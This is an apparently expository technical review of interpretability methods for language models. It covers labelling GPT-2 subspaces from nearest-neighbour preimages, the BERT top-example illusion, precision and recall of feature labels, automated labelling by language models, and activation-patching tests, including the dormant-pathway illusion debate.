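| Grammatical role of the current token | 6 | 64 |
| Position in the text | 7 | 32 |
| No clear label | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 128 |

Position and topic appear in both layers. In the later layer, the topic subspace has twice as many dimensions, and the local context covers a longer stretch of text. We would expect both changes if the model gathers more context from layer to layer. The label for grammatical role is looser than the others. It covers properties such as being the subject of a sentence or the first or last word of a clause, and Huang and Hahn say it need not match how a linguist would define these properties.

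There is no longer a subspace for the previous token, but there is a new one for the output of induction heads, which fits how those heads work. After layer 4, each token has information about the one before it, and the induction heads use this to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. By layer 9, they have written the result into the stream. In one search in the new subspace, the neighbours shared the year 79, copied from earlier in their texts. They included both ordinary text and task prompts about wars that began in such a year. Other searches in the same subspace returned texts where the copied token was "10" or "ant". The heads that copy years in the task prompts therefore seem to copy tokens much more generally.

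The four subspaces without a label make up a sixth of the dimensions after layer 9, but they account for about 43% of the variance in Huang and Hahn's figures. Two of them, with 32 dimensions each, have more variance than the largest subspace, which has 128. A few extreme tokens may be responsible, because variance depends on squared length. An activation of length 2,000 counts as much as 1,600 activations of length 50. Even so, the unlabelled subspaces account for too much of the variance to be treated as minor.

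### Lower thresholds and missing examples

Some searches returned too few texts at the threshold of 0.85. Huang and Hahn lowered it to 0.75 for "licence" in subspace 2, and to 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, for "under" in subspace 6 and for the year 79 after layer 9.

The search for "under", which follows "copyrighted work", shows why this can help. At 0.7, its neighbours included some tokens that follow "work" and others with "COPYRIGHT" in the text just before them. Huang and Hahn conclude that the subspace encodes both words, so a text with only one of them can't come very close. If each word adds a vector of the same length, perpendicular to the other, the query is (1, 1) and a neighbour with only one of the words is (1, 0). Their cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.707, which is below 0.85 and just above 0.7.

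By the same calculation, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.7 has only about half its squared length along the query's direction. The other half may be something quite different, so a label based on a low threshold can miss part of what the subspace encodes. In the search for 79, even task prompts with the same starting year fell below the usual threshold, so the subspace must also encode some other part of the context, which the label leaves out.

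Raising the threshold can make a label more precise if the values have a natural order. In the position subspace, a threshold of 0.99 left only texts with positions very close to the query's. Small errors remained, perhaps because NDM's training was imperfect or because the model no longer stores the exact position at this layer. Tokens have no such order, so a lower threshold may add related words, or texts that match only one of several things in the query.

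A fixed database also makes a short list of texts hard to interpret. The list may be short because the activation combines several properties, or because the right texts are missing from the database. Without a decoder to propose new inputs, researchers can only add more text. This was a particular problem for the subspace with the output of induction heads after layer 6. Many searches in it returned too few examples, and in many others the heads had copied nothing, so the neighbours mostly shared the current token. Huang and Hahn say they chose their two examples for this subspace because both show copying. The examples therefore show that the subspace can hold copied tokens, but not how often it does.

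### Finding the shared property in a long text

A reader only has to look at one word to identify the current token. A repeated word may have last appeared hundreds of tokens earlier, and a topic may depend on many words at once. The lists in the paper show only the most recent part of each text and five tokens after the query, so Huang and Hahn had to check the entire earlier text to confirm that "water" was repeated.

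To help with this, they calculated how much each earlier token contributes to the similarity with the query. Their method is a form of integrated gradients. Let e_i be the vector with which token i enters the first layer, and q the query's part in the subspace. They multiply all the starting vectors by α, for ten values of α from 0.1 to 1, and run the model up to the chosen layer each time. If g(α) is the part that results in the subspace, the score of token i is

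score(i) = e_i · average over α of [ ∂ cos(g(α), q) / ∂(α e_i) ]

The gradient measures how much a small change in a token's vector would change the similarity. Averaging over several values of α makes the score less dependent on the gradient at one point. The scores for each text are then divided by their sum so that they add up to 1.

While calculating this, they keep every attention weight fixed at its value for the original text, because this gave more plausible scores. The scores therefore reflect which information the heads moved, but not why the heads attended to those tokens. For example, when an induction head copies B in a text of the form "A B … A", only B gets a high score, although the head needed both A's to find it.

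Scores calculated with fixed attention weights can therefore miss part of the explanation. In the addition model, they would miss the digit that affected a head's output mainly by changing where the head attended.

Huang and Hahn warn that the scores are of limited use and tend to concentrate too much on the most recent token. The rest of the score is often spread thinly over many other tokens, so the scores are least reliable for distant context, where readers most need them. In their examples of repetition, Huang and Hahn multiplied the scores by 20 to make the highlighting visible.

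### Blind raters and random subspaces

Huang and Hahn write that the preimages are interpretable most of the time, but they give no count. They also don't report using raters who labelled the lists without knowing which subspace they came from. A reader who already believes that subspace 8 holds the topic will probably find a topic in the next list, because any group of texts shares one if it is described broadly enough. A fairer test would be to shuffle lists from several subspaces and ask raters to sort them by subspace.

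The paper also does not show preimages from random subspaces for comparison. Projecting vectors onto a random subspace of 128 dimensions roughly preserves the angles between them, so neighbours there should resemble neighbours in the whole space. Huang and Hahn expect neighbours in the whole space to share mainly their most recent tokens. A random subspace might therefore also fit the label "local context", which the paper gives to five of the eleven subspaces after layer 4.

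The labels for position and the previous token are much stronger evidence. If a random subspace contained information about the current token, inputs that are neighbours in it should tend to share that token. In subspace 6, neighbours share the previous token and hardly ever the current one, and in subspace 7 they share a position. This would be surprising unless NDM had separated these variables from the current token. The topic label is evidence of intermediate strength, since texts on the same subject also share many words.

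Researchers could easily run this comparison by replacing R with a random rotation, keeping the same subspace sizes, and building another set of indexes. Huang and Hahn have released their code and trained matrices, along with a web application for browsing preimages at all four layers. All the labels for each layer come from a single partition, so training a second partition from a different starting point would test whether the labels are stable.

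## When the top examples suggest the wrong label

Readers label subspaces like those in GPT-2 by noticing what a list of texts has in common, but the texts may share a property that the subspace doesn't encode. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the top texts for a single direction could suggest a convincing label when drawn from one collection and an unrelated label when drawn from another.

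### One neuron, three labels

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a whole sentence at once. For each sentence, they kept one 768-entry vector, taken from the last layer at the special token that starts every input. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They sorted each source's sentences by the value of a given neuron, here meaning one entry of the vector, and read the top ten.

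For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about what a particular song means. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the top sentences from novels, somebody took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. A researcher with only one of these sources would have had little reason to doubt the label it suggested.

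To find out how common this was, they annotated 25 randomly chosen neurons, 33 random directions and 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators judged whether each list had a pattern, which could be any shared property, including a topic, a word or the length of the sentences. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random sentences.

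| List | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The top examples clearly had more in common than random sentences. However, random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, and there is no particular reason to expect a model to store a concept along a randomly chosen direction. Finding a pattern is therefore almost no evidence that a direction is special.

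Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources. Their counts by source add up to only 25 lists for neurons, so this average may come from a handful of neurons. The comparison with random directions is the stronger result.

### Why random directions looked meaningful

This is partly because the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's source from its vector. The sentences furthest along a direction in the Quora data therefore lie in quite a different region from the furthest ones in the novels.

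This explains why the labels change, but not why each list has a pattern at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to local coherence. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so ten sentences from one small neighbourhood will share something, whichever direction was used to find them. They tested this by comparing the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each of those sentences to its nearest neighbours in the whole space. The overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004) and shows that neighbourhoods contribute to the patterns, but I don't think it establishes their claim that most patterns arise this way.

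A few odd sentences also kept reappearing among the top examples. In the Quora data, the most isolated 1% of sentences filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the effect persisted when the researchers removed the most isolated 1% of sentences, and even when they removed 10%. Differences between annotators also contributed, with one finding an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another finding 1.6.

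BERT may still have meaningful directions. The researchers also divided each source's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each token occurred in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-token pairs, the frequency rose or fell steadily through the five groups in all four sources. By chance, this would happen in a single source for 1.7% of pairs and almost never in all four. Top-ten lists are a poor way to find such directions, because each sentence involves many concepts and the ten may share one unrelated to the direction.

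### Which errors get worse in a subspace

The study used whole-sentence vectors from BERT's last layer and checked two earlier layers only informally, so its percentages may not apply to single tokens in GPT-2. Its explanation probably does apply, and it is a bigger problem for subspaces because a preimage consists of neighbours by definition, while BERT's top sentences only tended to be neighbours. If similar texts generally produce similar activations, even an arbitrary subspace will return coherent lists.

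Missing counterexamples are also a bigger problem for a subspace than for a single direction. Each query in a subspace has its own list of nearest inputs, so the database needs enough varied text around each query. A million activations can be enough for a direction but still leave many regions of a subspace with examples from only one kind of document.

A label based on the inputs with the highest coordinates along a direction may be wrong for inputs with moderate ones. The same can happen in a subspace if we rank inputs by the length of their projections. If we search by cosine similarity instead, the label may fit the closest neighbours but not those near the similarity threshold.

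Finally, a label can fit every top example but also fit many inputs on which the direction is inactive. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE direction that was active on "station", "static" and "Stanford", which suggests the label "words beginning with 'sta'". But the direction was apparently inactive on "state", which had its own direction. A list of top examples can't reveal this exception, because it only includes inputs on which the direction is active.

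A subspace gives more chances to test a label than a direction does. A specific label for the whole subspace, such as "previous token", predicts the result of every new search, so any search could prove it wrong.

### Precision and recall for "previous token is 'under'"

We can measure errors of this kind by treating a label as a rule for guessing which inputs are in the preimage. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define the two basic measures this way:

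recall = inputs in the preimage that fit the label / all inputs in the preimage

precision = inputs in the preimage that fit the label / all inputs that fit the label

They wrote these definitions for neurons, with "strongly active" in place of "in the preimage".

Suppose a database has a million tokens, and a search around one "a" that follows "under" returns 400 of them. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are realistic for English.

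| Label | Fit, within the preimage | Fit, in the whole database | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token is a preposition | 396 | 120,000 | 0.99 | 0.003 |
| Previous token is "under" | 360 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Previous two tokens are "work under" | 40 | 44 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

Someone who reads only the preimage can judge a label only by its recall, and "preposition" has the best recall. The label "work under" has the best precision but misses nine tenths of the preimage. Intersection over union combines the two measures by dividing the number of tokens that are in the preimage and fit the label by the number that meet at least one of these conditions. The sensible label, "under", scores highest at 0.56, compared with 0.10 for "work under" and 0.003 for "preposition".

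Plain accuracy would be useless here because it barely separates the label "under" from a label that fits no tokens. The first is wrong on about 280 tokens in a million and the other on about 400, so their accuracies are 99.97% and 99.96%.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures on units from vision and language models. They took the correct labels for a unit, then either removed half of the positive labels or doubled their number by adding wrong ones at random, and checked whether the score dropped. Recall never dropped when they added wrong labels. Only five measures clearly passed both tests, including correlation and intersection over union. Correlation failed when half of the inputs were top examples and half were random, a common way to save money.

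### Checking a label step by step

To check the label "previous token" for an entire subspace, a researcher should set aside some of the texts before reading any lists of top examples, write the label from the remaining texts, and test it on the ones set aside. Neuron 221 shows why the test set should include different kinds of source, such as novels, code and forum posts.

Researchers labelling a subspace should read examples from the whole range of similarity, because reading only the closest ones tends to produce a label that is too narrow. For a preimage with a threshold of 0.85, they should read some neighbours with similarity close to 1, some just above 0.85 and some just below it.

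The next step is to look for near misses, inputs that resemble the examples but lie outside the preimage. Random inputs are too easy to reject. With 100 tokens from the preimage and 100 random ones from outside it, the label "under" is correct for about 95% of the tokens and "preposition" for about 93.5%, so the test barely distinguishes the two labels. If the 100 tokens from outside all follow other prepositions, "under" is still correct for 95%, but "preposition" falls to 49.5%. It also helps to read the 240 tokens that follow "under" but lie outside the preimage. If most of them have an unusual word before "under", the subspace probably encodes part of that word too.

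Now the researcher can test the label on new queries. They might pick 50 tokens from the reserved texts and, before running the searches, write down what the label predicts about each token's neighbours (for instance, that they all follow "the"). A program can calculate precision and recall if the label is about the previous token, but if it is about topics, someone who hasn't seen the original lists has to judge which texts fit.

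These judges make mistakes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured an error rate of about 13% among paid online raters of images, even for clear concepts such as lizards. If a concept occurs in 600 of a million inputs, a rater with that error rate would wrongly report it about 130,000 times. Rating every image for one label would have cost about $600. The researchers cut the cost about 150-fold by showing raters mainly the images that mattered most for the estimate, correcting for this selection, and combining several ratings of each image using the known error rate.

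Another test, described in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), is to generate new texts that fit a label and check whether they activate the feature. For our example, we could write twenty sentences containing "under" and check whether the next token falls in the preimage. This estimates precision but not recall, so it favours labels that are too narrow.

The last control, which is missing for GPT-2's labels, is a blind comparison with random subspaces. The lists shown to raters should be equally long, rather than cut off at the same cosine similarity, because typical similarities differ between subspaces. If raters find a pattern in 80% of the lists from learned subspaces and 82% of the lists from random ones, as happened with BERT's neurons and random directions, the 80% is not evidence that the method works.

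### Labels written by language models

A person can label eleven subspaces, but a large SAE has far too many directions for that. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the labels instead. GPT-4 received passages with a neuron's activation at each token and described what the active tokens had in common. In a step called simulation, a model given only that description predicted the neuron's activations on other passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

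They did this for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. In its post about the work, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had labels that scored at least 0.8. Even these scores were probably too high. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all inputs about a concept and on no others, and found high error rates even among the highest-confidence labels.

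Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced simulation with simpler questions. In detection, a model reads the label and decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether they are the active ones. A label that names the right word but omits the required context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, against about $200,000 with earlier methods.

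They also tested how the choice of examples affects the label, on more than 500 SAE features. Each test used 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't. Labels written from top examples alone were better for ruling out inactive passages, but their accuracy fell faster on weakly active ones. Labels written from the whole range covered more of the weak activations but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Sampling more widely therefore partly replaces one error with another, so researchers need to check both precision and recall.

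Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, these labels came from passages of only 32 tokens, which would often be too short to show that a subspace encodes repetition or a topic.

Later work compared the scores with random baselines. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for trained transformers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a trained language model but kept parts of the SAE at random values. It tested 200 features from each version and found scores comparable to those of fully trained SAEs. Even when a random projection determined which inputs activated each feature,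 about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

Such labels can be correct. Even a random network gives each token its own vector, so one of its features can respond to the single word that the label names. But the score can't show that the model learned the feature in training or that the SAE learned to find it.

A score also needs to be reasonably stable before it can tell us which labels to trust. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, took about 250 SAE features from each of two models and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that the change made no difference, and they call anything below 0.5 poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B:

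| What they changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.02, −0.05 |
| Collection of texts | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.86, 0.93 |

Scores depended more on which examples were drawn than on which model wrote the label, except when labels were scored by fuzzing. This instability doesn't show in average scores. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts, while the scores of individual features rose and fell. Some of the variation between collections may be real, since a feature can be specific to one kind of text, but that can't explain the variation between random draws from the same collection.

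These fuzzing results are hard to reconcile with those of Paulo and colleagues, who found that fuzzing scores agree well with human raters. A score that depends heavily on which examples are drawn should not agree that well, so the two versions of the test, or the features they used, probably differ in some important way. Until someone explains the disagreement, it would be unwise to rely on fuzzing alone.

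Kim and colleagues checked the labels that three language models had each written for 16,384 SAE features from Gemma-2-9B. Three specialists judged between 138 and 168 features or pairs of features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. By this count, 45% to 51% of the features had a good label. I wouldn't put much weight on that range, because the classifier's judgments agreed poorly with a reference set of 233 features that one author had labelled with a language model's help.

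Of the features in the reference set that had no coherent pattern, a rule based only on automatic scores accepted 58% as well explained and correctly identified only 10%. The specialists' results, including the classifier's judgments, correctly identified 67% to 87%. The reference set reflects the author's interpretation of the categories, which weakens this comparison, but it still suggests that a good score doesn't justify skipping the examples.

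### Using an imperfect label as a hypothesis

OpenAI presented its automatic labels as imperfect from the start, and found that they scored better when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised each label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Paulo and colleagues argue that labels are now cheap enough to write in bulk and filter afterwards. In their tests, the automatic labels were about as good as those written by a person, so having people write the labels would not in itself solve the problem of wrong labels.

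*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, likewise treats a label as a hypothesis to test on new examples and difficult near misses. It also recommends checking whether the same description fits unrelated features. The label "local context" would do badly on that check because it fits five of GPT-2's eleven subspaces after layer 4.

A wrong label can help if it is specific enough to check. In Kim and colleagues' study, one specialist could find no pattern in a feature's examples and took a suggestion from the machine-written labels, "careful examination of records". The specialist reread the examples with this in mind, found several mismatches, and rejected the label.

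Reading the label first can also mislead. Another specialist saw the label "missing", searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label. The specialist later found paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. This person reversed three judgments in this way, while the two who read the examples first made no such reversals. Three people are too few to settle which order is better, but forming an opinion from the examples before looking at the label takes no extra effort.

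Even a label with perfect precision and recall describes only the inputs. OpenAI's example is a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might help count sentences, and the label "full stops" would be equally accurate in both cases. To find out which it does, researchers have to change the activation and watch the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a separate illusion that this method can produce.

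## Testing subspaces by swapping their contents

Huang and Hahn tested whether later layers use the information encoded in GPT-2's subspaces. They took pairs of inputs that differ in one piece of information and patched one subspace at a time. If the model stores that information in one subspace, swapping that subspace's contents should change the prediction, and swapping any other subspace's contents should barely change it.

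### How a swap works

Let h_clean be the activation that the original input produces at some layer and token, and h_changed the activation from the altered input at the same place. R is the rotation that NDM learned. The swap has three steps:

1. Rotate both activations: ĥ_clean = R h_clean and ĥ_changed = R h_changed.
2. Copy ĥ_clean, but take the entries for subspace s from ĥ_changed. Call the result ĥ_patched.
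3. Rotate back: h_patched = Rᵀ ĥ_patched.

The model then finishes its computation from h_patched. If R_s contains only the rows of R for subspace s, the three steps reduce to

h_patched = h_clean + R_sᵀR_s (h_changed − h_clean)

The swap changes the activation only within the subspace, and only by as much as the two inputs' activations differ there. For example, suppose the clean activation is (3, 4, 0, 2), the changed one is (6, 8, 1, 0), and the subspaces are the first two and the last two entries, with no rotation. Swapping the second subspace into the clean activation gives (3, 4, 1, 0).

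### Five tests on two known circuits

Huang and Hahn needed tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out what information GPT-2 Small moves, and where. Four of their five tests use the sentences with two names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model finds the answer in stages:

- By the end of layer 4, the token after each name has stored that name as its previous token, so "and" holds "Mary" and "went" holds "John".
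- By the end of layer 6, induction heads at the second "John" have used this to find "went", and have copied the position of the first "John", which was the second of the two names.
- By the end of layer 8, other heads have passed this position and the name "John" to the last token.
- In the layers after that, the name movers use both pieces of information to avoid "John" and copy "Mary".

The fifth test uses the sentences about how long a war lasted. If the war began in 1732, attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the 32 to the last token, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of larger numbers.

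| Test | Information changed | Where the swap happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous token | After layer 4, at the token after each name |
| 2 | Position of the repeated name | After layer 6, at its second occurrence |
| 3 | Position of the repeated name | After layer 8, at the last token |
| 4 | Which name is repeated | After layer 8, at the last token |
| 5 | Last two digits of the starting year | After layer 9, at the last token |

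If researchers swap a subspace's contents too early, a later head may write the original information back into the stream, and if they swap too late, some heads have already used it. For the sentences with names, each swap comes after the heads that bring the information and before the heads that use it. The fifth test is less clean because its swap comes after the MLPs in layers 8 and 9 have used the starting year.

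For the first three tests, the changed input swaps the names in the opening clause, giving "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". For test 4, it swaps them throughout, so the repeated name is now "Mary" but still comes second in the opening clause. For test 5, it changes the starting year to one ending in 01.

The first four tests measure the effect of a swap as the drop in the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before scores are converted into probabilities. Test 5 measures the drop in the total probability of all the correct numbers, such as 33 to 99. Huang and Hahn averaged each effect over 1,000 prompts with random names, nouns, years and sentence patterns.

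### Measuring concentration with the Gini coefficient

To turn a list of effects into one number, Huang and Hahn used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |Δ_i − Δ_j| / (2 S Σ_i Δ_i)

Here Δ_i is the effect of swapping subspace i, and S is the number of subspaces. If all the effects are equal, G is 0. If one subspace accounts for the entire effect, G is 1 − 1/S, or 0.92 for 13 subspaces.

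In test 5, the effects for the 13 subspaces after layer 9, in percentage points of probability and from largest to smallest, were

29.7, 5.4, 1.9, 1.8, 1.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3

They add up to 45.0. The differences between all pairs, counting each pair in both orders, add up to 841.2, so

G = 841.2 / (2 × 13 × 45.0) = 0.72

Two thirds of the summed effect came from subspace 4, which has only a twelfth of the dimensions.

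A partition can also get a high coefficient just because it has one very large subspace and many tiny ones. The large subspace would contain almost all information of every kind, so it would have by far the largest effect in every test. Huang and Hahn therefore calculated a second coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions. This second coefficient was 0.67 for test 5.

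Huang and Hahn's results for GPT-2 show why this correction matters. They split the unrotated entries of the residual stream into groups of the same sizes as NDM's subspaces. The effects in test 1 were almost proportional to group size, from nearly 0.4 for the groups of 128 to less than 0.1 for those of 32. The unequal sizes alone gave a coefficient of 0.33. Dividing by dimension reduced it to 0.05.

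A partition can still score well after dividing by dimension if PCA packs most of the variation into a few small subspaces, since these would hold a lot of every kind of information per dimension. The third coefficient therefore uses the effect divided by the subspace's variance. It was 0.78 for test 5. A good partition should score well on all three coefficients.

After looking at several lists of raw effects, Huang and Hahn counted a coefficient above 0.6 as good. At around 0.5, the effect was spread over quite a few subspaces, and below 0.3 they saw no real concentration.

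### How NDM compared with other partitions

The overall score is the average of 15 coefficients, three for each test:

| Partition | Average |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE directions | 0.56 |
| PCA, with the most variable directions in the smallest subspaces | 0.38 |
| PCA, with the most variable directions in the largest subspaces | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| No rotation | 0.21 |

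Huang and Hahn compared NDM with clusters of SAE directions because swapping single directions would make little sense. If separate directions encode "John" and "Mary" as the previous token, swapping only one of them would leave the activation encoding either no previous token or two. They therefore adapted Engels and colleagues' clustering method so that the clusters formed a complete partition of the space.

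These are the coefficients for each test, in the order plain effect, effect per dimension, effect per unit of variance:

| Test | NDM | SAE clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.61, 0.41, 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.38 | 0.73, 0.39, 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.31, 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.56, 0.61 |

The clusters did better on three of the 15 coefficients. Two are for the plain effect in tests 3 and 4, where the clusters scored only 0.39 and 0.31 per dimension, so much of their apparent concentration probably comes from having one large subspace. The third is for effect per unit of variance in test 3. NDM's most important subspace in that test is the odd one after layer 8 in which the end-of-sequence token has a very long activation. This makes the variance large, which would explain why dividing by it lowers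 NDM's score.

Test 4 is better evidence of a weakness in NDM. Its coefficients of 0.50 and 0.55 are below Huang and Hahn's own standard, so the partition doesn't put the repeated name in any one subspace.

The average of 0.71 also somewhat overstates NDM's performance, because Huang and Hahn chose its settings using these same tests. Across the 24 combinations of settings they tried, the average ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, with a median of 0.63. Testing NDM on a circuit that wasn't used to choose the settings would give a fairer estimate.

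The comparison with SAE clusters is more reliable than the exact score. Huang and Hahn also selected the clusters' settings on these tests, and the best of the 13 cluster results they report was 0.56. All but two of NDM's 24 combinations scored higher. The best cluster partition has only seven to nine subspaces per layer, which lowers the highest possible coefficient to between 0.86 and 0.89, but that reduction is too small to explain the gap.

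With the best settings, NDM's average fell from 0.71 to 0.61 when the activations came from OpenWebText instead of MiniPile, even though OpenWebText is similar to GPT-2's own training data. Huang and Hahn suspect that MiniPile worked better because it is more varied. A partition therefore depends on the training text as well as the model.

### Do the labels match the effects?

Test 1 gives the clearest match between a label and an effect. Huang and Hahn had labelled subspace 6 after layer 4 "previous token" from its preimages. Swapping its contents reduced the logit difference by 3.60, while the next largest effect was 0.03. If the label is right, the swap makes "and" hold "John" and "went" hold "Mary". The induction heads at the second "John" should then find the wrong token and copy the wrong position, and the model should avoid "Mary" instead of "John". The preimages came mostly from ordinary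 text and the swaps used only the sentences with names, so the label and the swap's effect support each other quite well.

The most important subspaces in tests 2 and 5 are those where some preimages showed the output of induction heads. This fits too, since bringing the starting year to the end of a sentence about a war is roughly a matter of copying an earlier token.

Test 3 is harder to interpret because the subspace with the largest effect has no clear label. Its effect was 2.31, compared with 0.78 and 0.30 for the next two subspaces, but the effect of the swap is the only evidence for what this subspace holds.

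### Waking a dormant pathway

Swapping a subspace's contents can change the model's prediction even if the model doesn't use that subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda) describes how this happens. Two dimensions are enough to show the effect.

Suppose the first coordinate differs between two inputs, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate is always 0, but later layers would react if it had any other value. The clean activation is (−1, 0) and the changed one is (1, 0). Swapping either coordinate has no effect on the prediction, because later layers don't use the first and the second is 0 in both activations.

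Now swap along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The clean activation's coordinate along it is −0.71 and the changed one's is 0.71, so the swap adds 1.41 times the direction:

(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, a value that no real input produces, and the prediction changes. The difference between the inputs comes from a disconnected direction, and the change in the prediction comes from a dormant one. The model uses neither, but a researcher who tested only the diagonal would conclude that the diagonal carries the information.

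Makelov and colleagues found a real example in the sentences with names. The MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 numbers, which its second matrix reduces to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything that follows. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes very little to the task. Even so, distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping along it changes the answer, produced a direction there that seemed to work.

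They compared it with a direction that DAS found in the residual stream after layer 8. Each percentage is the share of the original logit difference that the swap removed. Above 100%, the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one on average.

| What they swapped | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
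| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect came from the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. Using 100 dimensions instead of one didn't solve the problem. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect can't depend on anything the MLP learned.

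The residual stream is less prone to this because all later computation at a token has to go through it. Every part of the stream after layer 8 is connected to at least one later layer, so they removed the part that the three main name movers can't read, and the effect hardly changed.

They also checked the trained direction without swapping anything. They used the name movers' weights to calculate which direction in the stream would most strongly shift attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the trained direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and supporting any successful swap with similar evidence about which components write to a direction and which read from it.

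The average logit difference in their sentences was about 3.5, so swapping the entire stream after layer 8 removed roughly 4.3. NDM's top subspace in test 3 removed 2.31, which suggests that it holds only about half of what the model uses, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different sentences. The Gini coefficient doesn't capture this because it measures how the effects are divided among the subspaces, not whether the largest effect is most of what a full swap would produce. In test 1, by contrast, a drop of 3.60 is about enough to wipe out the model's preference for the right name.

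### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions exist, but they reject the name "interpretability illusion". They argue that inputs normally cause variation in directions that the next matrix ignores, so a direction that the model uses may well have a disconnected part. They therefore see finding such a direction as a discovery about how the network represents information rather than a sign that the method has failed.

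They illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. For an input x, the network computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. The illusion arises because swapping along the diagonal between the first two values has the same effect on the output as swapping the third.

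Wu and colleagues apply the test from the table to (0, 0, 1), the direction that should pass. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they use this remainder to carry the input 5 into a run with the input 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. By this test, the genuine direction would also count as an illusion.

But this figure depends on using a vector of length 0.45, and the formula for swapping along a direction requires length 1. Rescaling the vector to (0, 0.89, 0.45) gives an output of 5, which preserves the entire effect. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would increase the loss, but here it does the opposite.

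But this doesn't fix the test in the toy network. The output is a single number, so only one direction can affect it, and the illusory diagonal reduces to that same direction once its disconnected part is removed. After rescaling, the genuine direction and the illusory one both pass. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden values can swap the two directions' roles.

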